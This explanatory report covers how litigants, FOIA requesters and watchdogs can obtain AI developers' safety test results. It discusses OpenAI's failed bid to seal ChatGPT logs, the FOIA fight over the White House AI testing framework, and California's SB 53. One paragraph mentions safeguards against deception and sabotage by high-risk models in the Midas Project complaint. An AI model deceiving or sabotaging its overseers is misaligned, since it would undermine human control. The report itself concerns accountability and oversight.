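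OpenAI wanted to keep parts of the complaints sealed. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the company cited a Canadian police investigation, a federal law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December. No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, and British Columbia opposed it. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that she also ruled OpenAI had not shown that the communications law "applies to ChatGPT".

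The judge allowed redactions of weapon-making instructions and a name, and set 8 December for release of the rest. The ruling decides only what the public can read, not whether OpenAI was negligent. It also concerns conversations with a user, and a developer might have better reasons to seal an unpublished test. But the public has a much stronger right to read court files than material the two sides exchange in discovery. If a claimant attaches a test to an important motion, the developer must therefore justify keeping it secret.

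New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, and the jury saw a large amount of the company's internal correspondence. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The penalty was $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The case concerned social media, but a jury could compare an AI developer's public safety claims with its private test results in the same way.

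### Protect Democracy's request for the federal framework

People without a legal claim can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records without showing an injury but doesn't cover a developer's own files. FOIA has probably become more important for AI testing since June 2026. That month, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the president's order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

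On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the White House's framework for testing AI models, the framework's legal basis, the names of the companies taking part and the terms of their participation. It sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group argues that the records would lose their value within weeks, because developers keep releasing models and Congress had to decide whether to renew related legal protections. The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks and thresholds, so even a complete victory would reveal the rules of the testing scheme but not how any model scored. Hickok (2026) argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the public can't obtain the test criteria or the results through information requests.

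The government first released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) found almost everything redacted except the names of two White House officials. On 15 September, the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories of records.

The National Cyber Director's office replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office did so despite a September agreement. Such agreements usually settle what an agency will search for and by when, so the refusal may not have broken this one.

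Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index the government provided of the records it withheld.

| Records | Main grounds for withholding | How strong the grounds look |
|---|---|---|
| The seven-page framework, dated 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity law; internal deliberation and presidential communications | Doubtful in part. An official had said the framework was unclassified, and the security exemption covers only classified material |
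| A seven-page draft executive order | Internal deliberation and legal advice | Strong, because drafts and legal advice are what this exemption protects |
| 28 emails and letters naming "trusted partners", 46 pages | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information | Fairly strong, because the names come from developers' customer lists |

The government could answer the first point by showing that it classified the framework later, which its own rules allow under strict conditions. It also has a real security argument for withholding the list of partners, since hackers would be interested in which organisations have early access to a powerful model. But agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government's claim that none of the 60 pages contains such a part is hard to believe for a framework it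 shared with developers. A judge can read the pages in private to check.

No ruling on the exemptions appears to have followed by early December. The refusal alone took 12 weeks from the request, although FOIA normally gives agencies 20 working days to respond. Other requesters may wait longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that even simple requests to the Education Department took 171 days on average.

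### California's records exemption

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of report from the state's Public Records Act: incident reports, developers' summaries of risks from internal use, and reports by covered employees. A journalist who requests them from the Office of Emergency Services has no right to see them.

The exemption encourages developers to describe weaknesses they haven't fixed, and it protects employees who might otherwise be identified. But it covers a whole report, even if most of it is harmless, and it has no end date. A better rule would protect employees permanently and release incident reports, with dangerous details removed, a year or so after the developer fixes the problem. From 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries of incidents and employee reports, but in anonymised and combined form, so readers won't be able to check a particular developer's claim.

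The exemption doesn't stop a claimant from requesting the developer's own copy in discovery. The Raine family could therefore ask for a relevant report that a newspaper could not get.

### Complaints to a regulator

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog that suspects a breach has to persuade him to act. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

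OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put the model in that category, but the group said the company did not appear to have added the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026). It had explained this in the safety report released with the model.

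An explanation released with the model is less convincing than one published beforehand, but it may still record what OpenAI meant all along. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any action, so neither reading has official backing. Investigators often won't confirm that a case exists, so a watchdog may not know whether they dismissed its complaint or are still investigating it.

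Employees can give a regulator much better evidence than outsiders can. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. An engineer who works on something else and sees a deleted test result may have to rely instead on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

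Attorneys general can also act without a formal complaint. In August 2026, several of them wrote a letter criticising OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated before the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They cited press reports. Unlike journalists or watchdogs, attorneys general can generally follow such a letter with a demand for documents.

### Which route suits whom

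| | Lawsuit | Public-records request | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People with an injury and a plausible legal claim; state attorneys general | Anyone | Anyone, with special protection for some employees |
| How long it takes | Often years; New Mexico needed more than two to get a verdict | 20 working days on paper, often months in practice, and longer with a court case | No fixed time; the regulator may never act |
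| What the person sees | Potentially the developer's tests, transcripts and messages, though some may be for lawyers and experts only | The government's copies, without the exempt parts | Usually nothing; the regulator may see a great deal |
| What can become public | Material in court files or open court, unless a judge seals it | Everything the agency releases | The complaint, and any evidence the regulator later publishes or uses in court |

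A lawsuit is the best way to see a developer's test results, but it is open to the fewest people and usually comes after the harm. Suppose a biologist doubts a developer's claim that its model can't help with biological weapons. She has no injury to sue over, and the government may not have the test results or may classify them. She can complain to California's Attorney General that the claim is misleading, but her complaint will be much stronger if an employee who has seen the results supports it.
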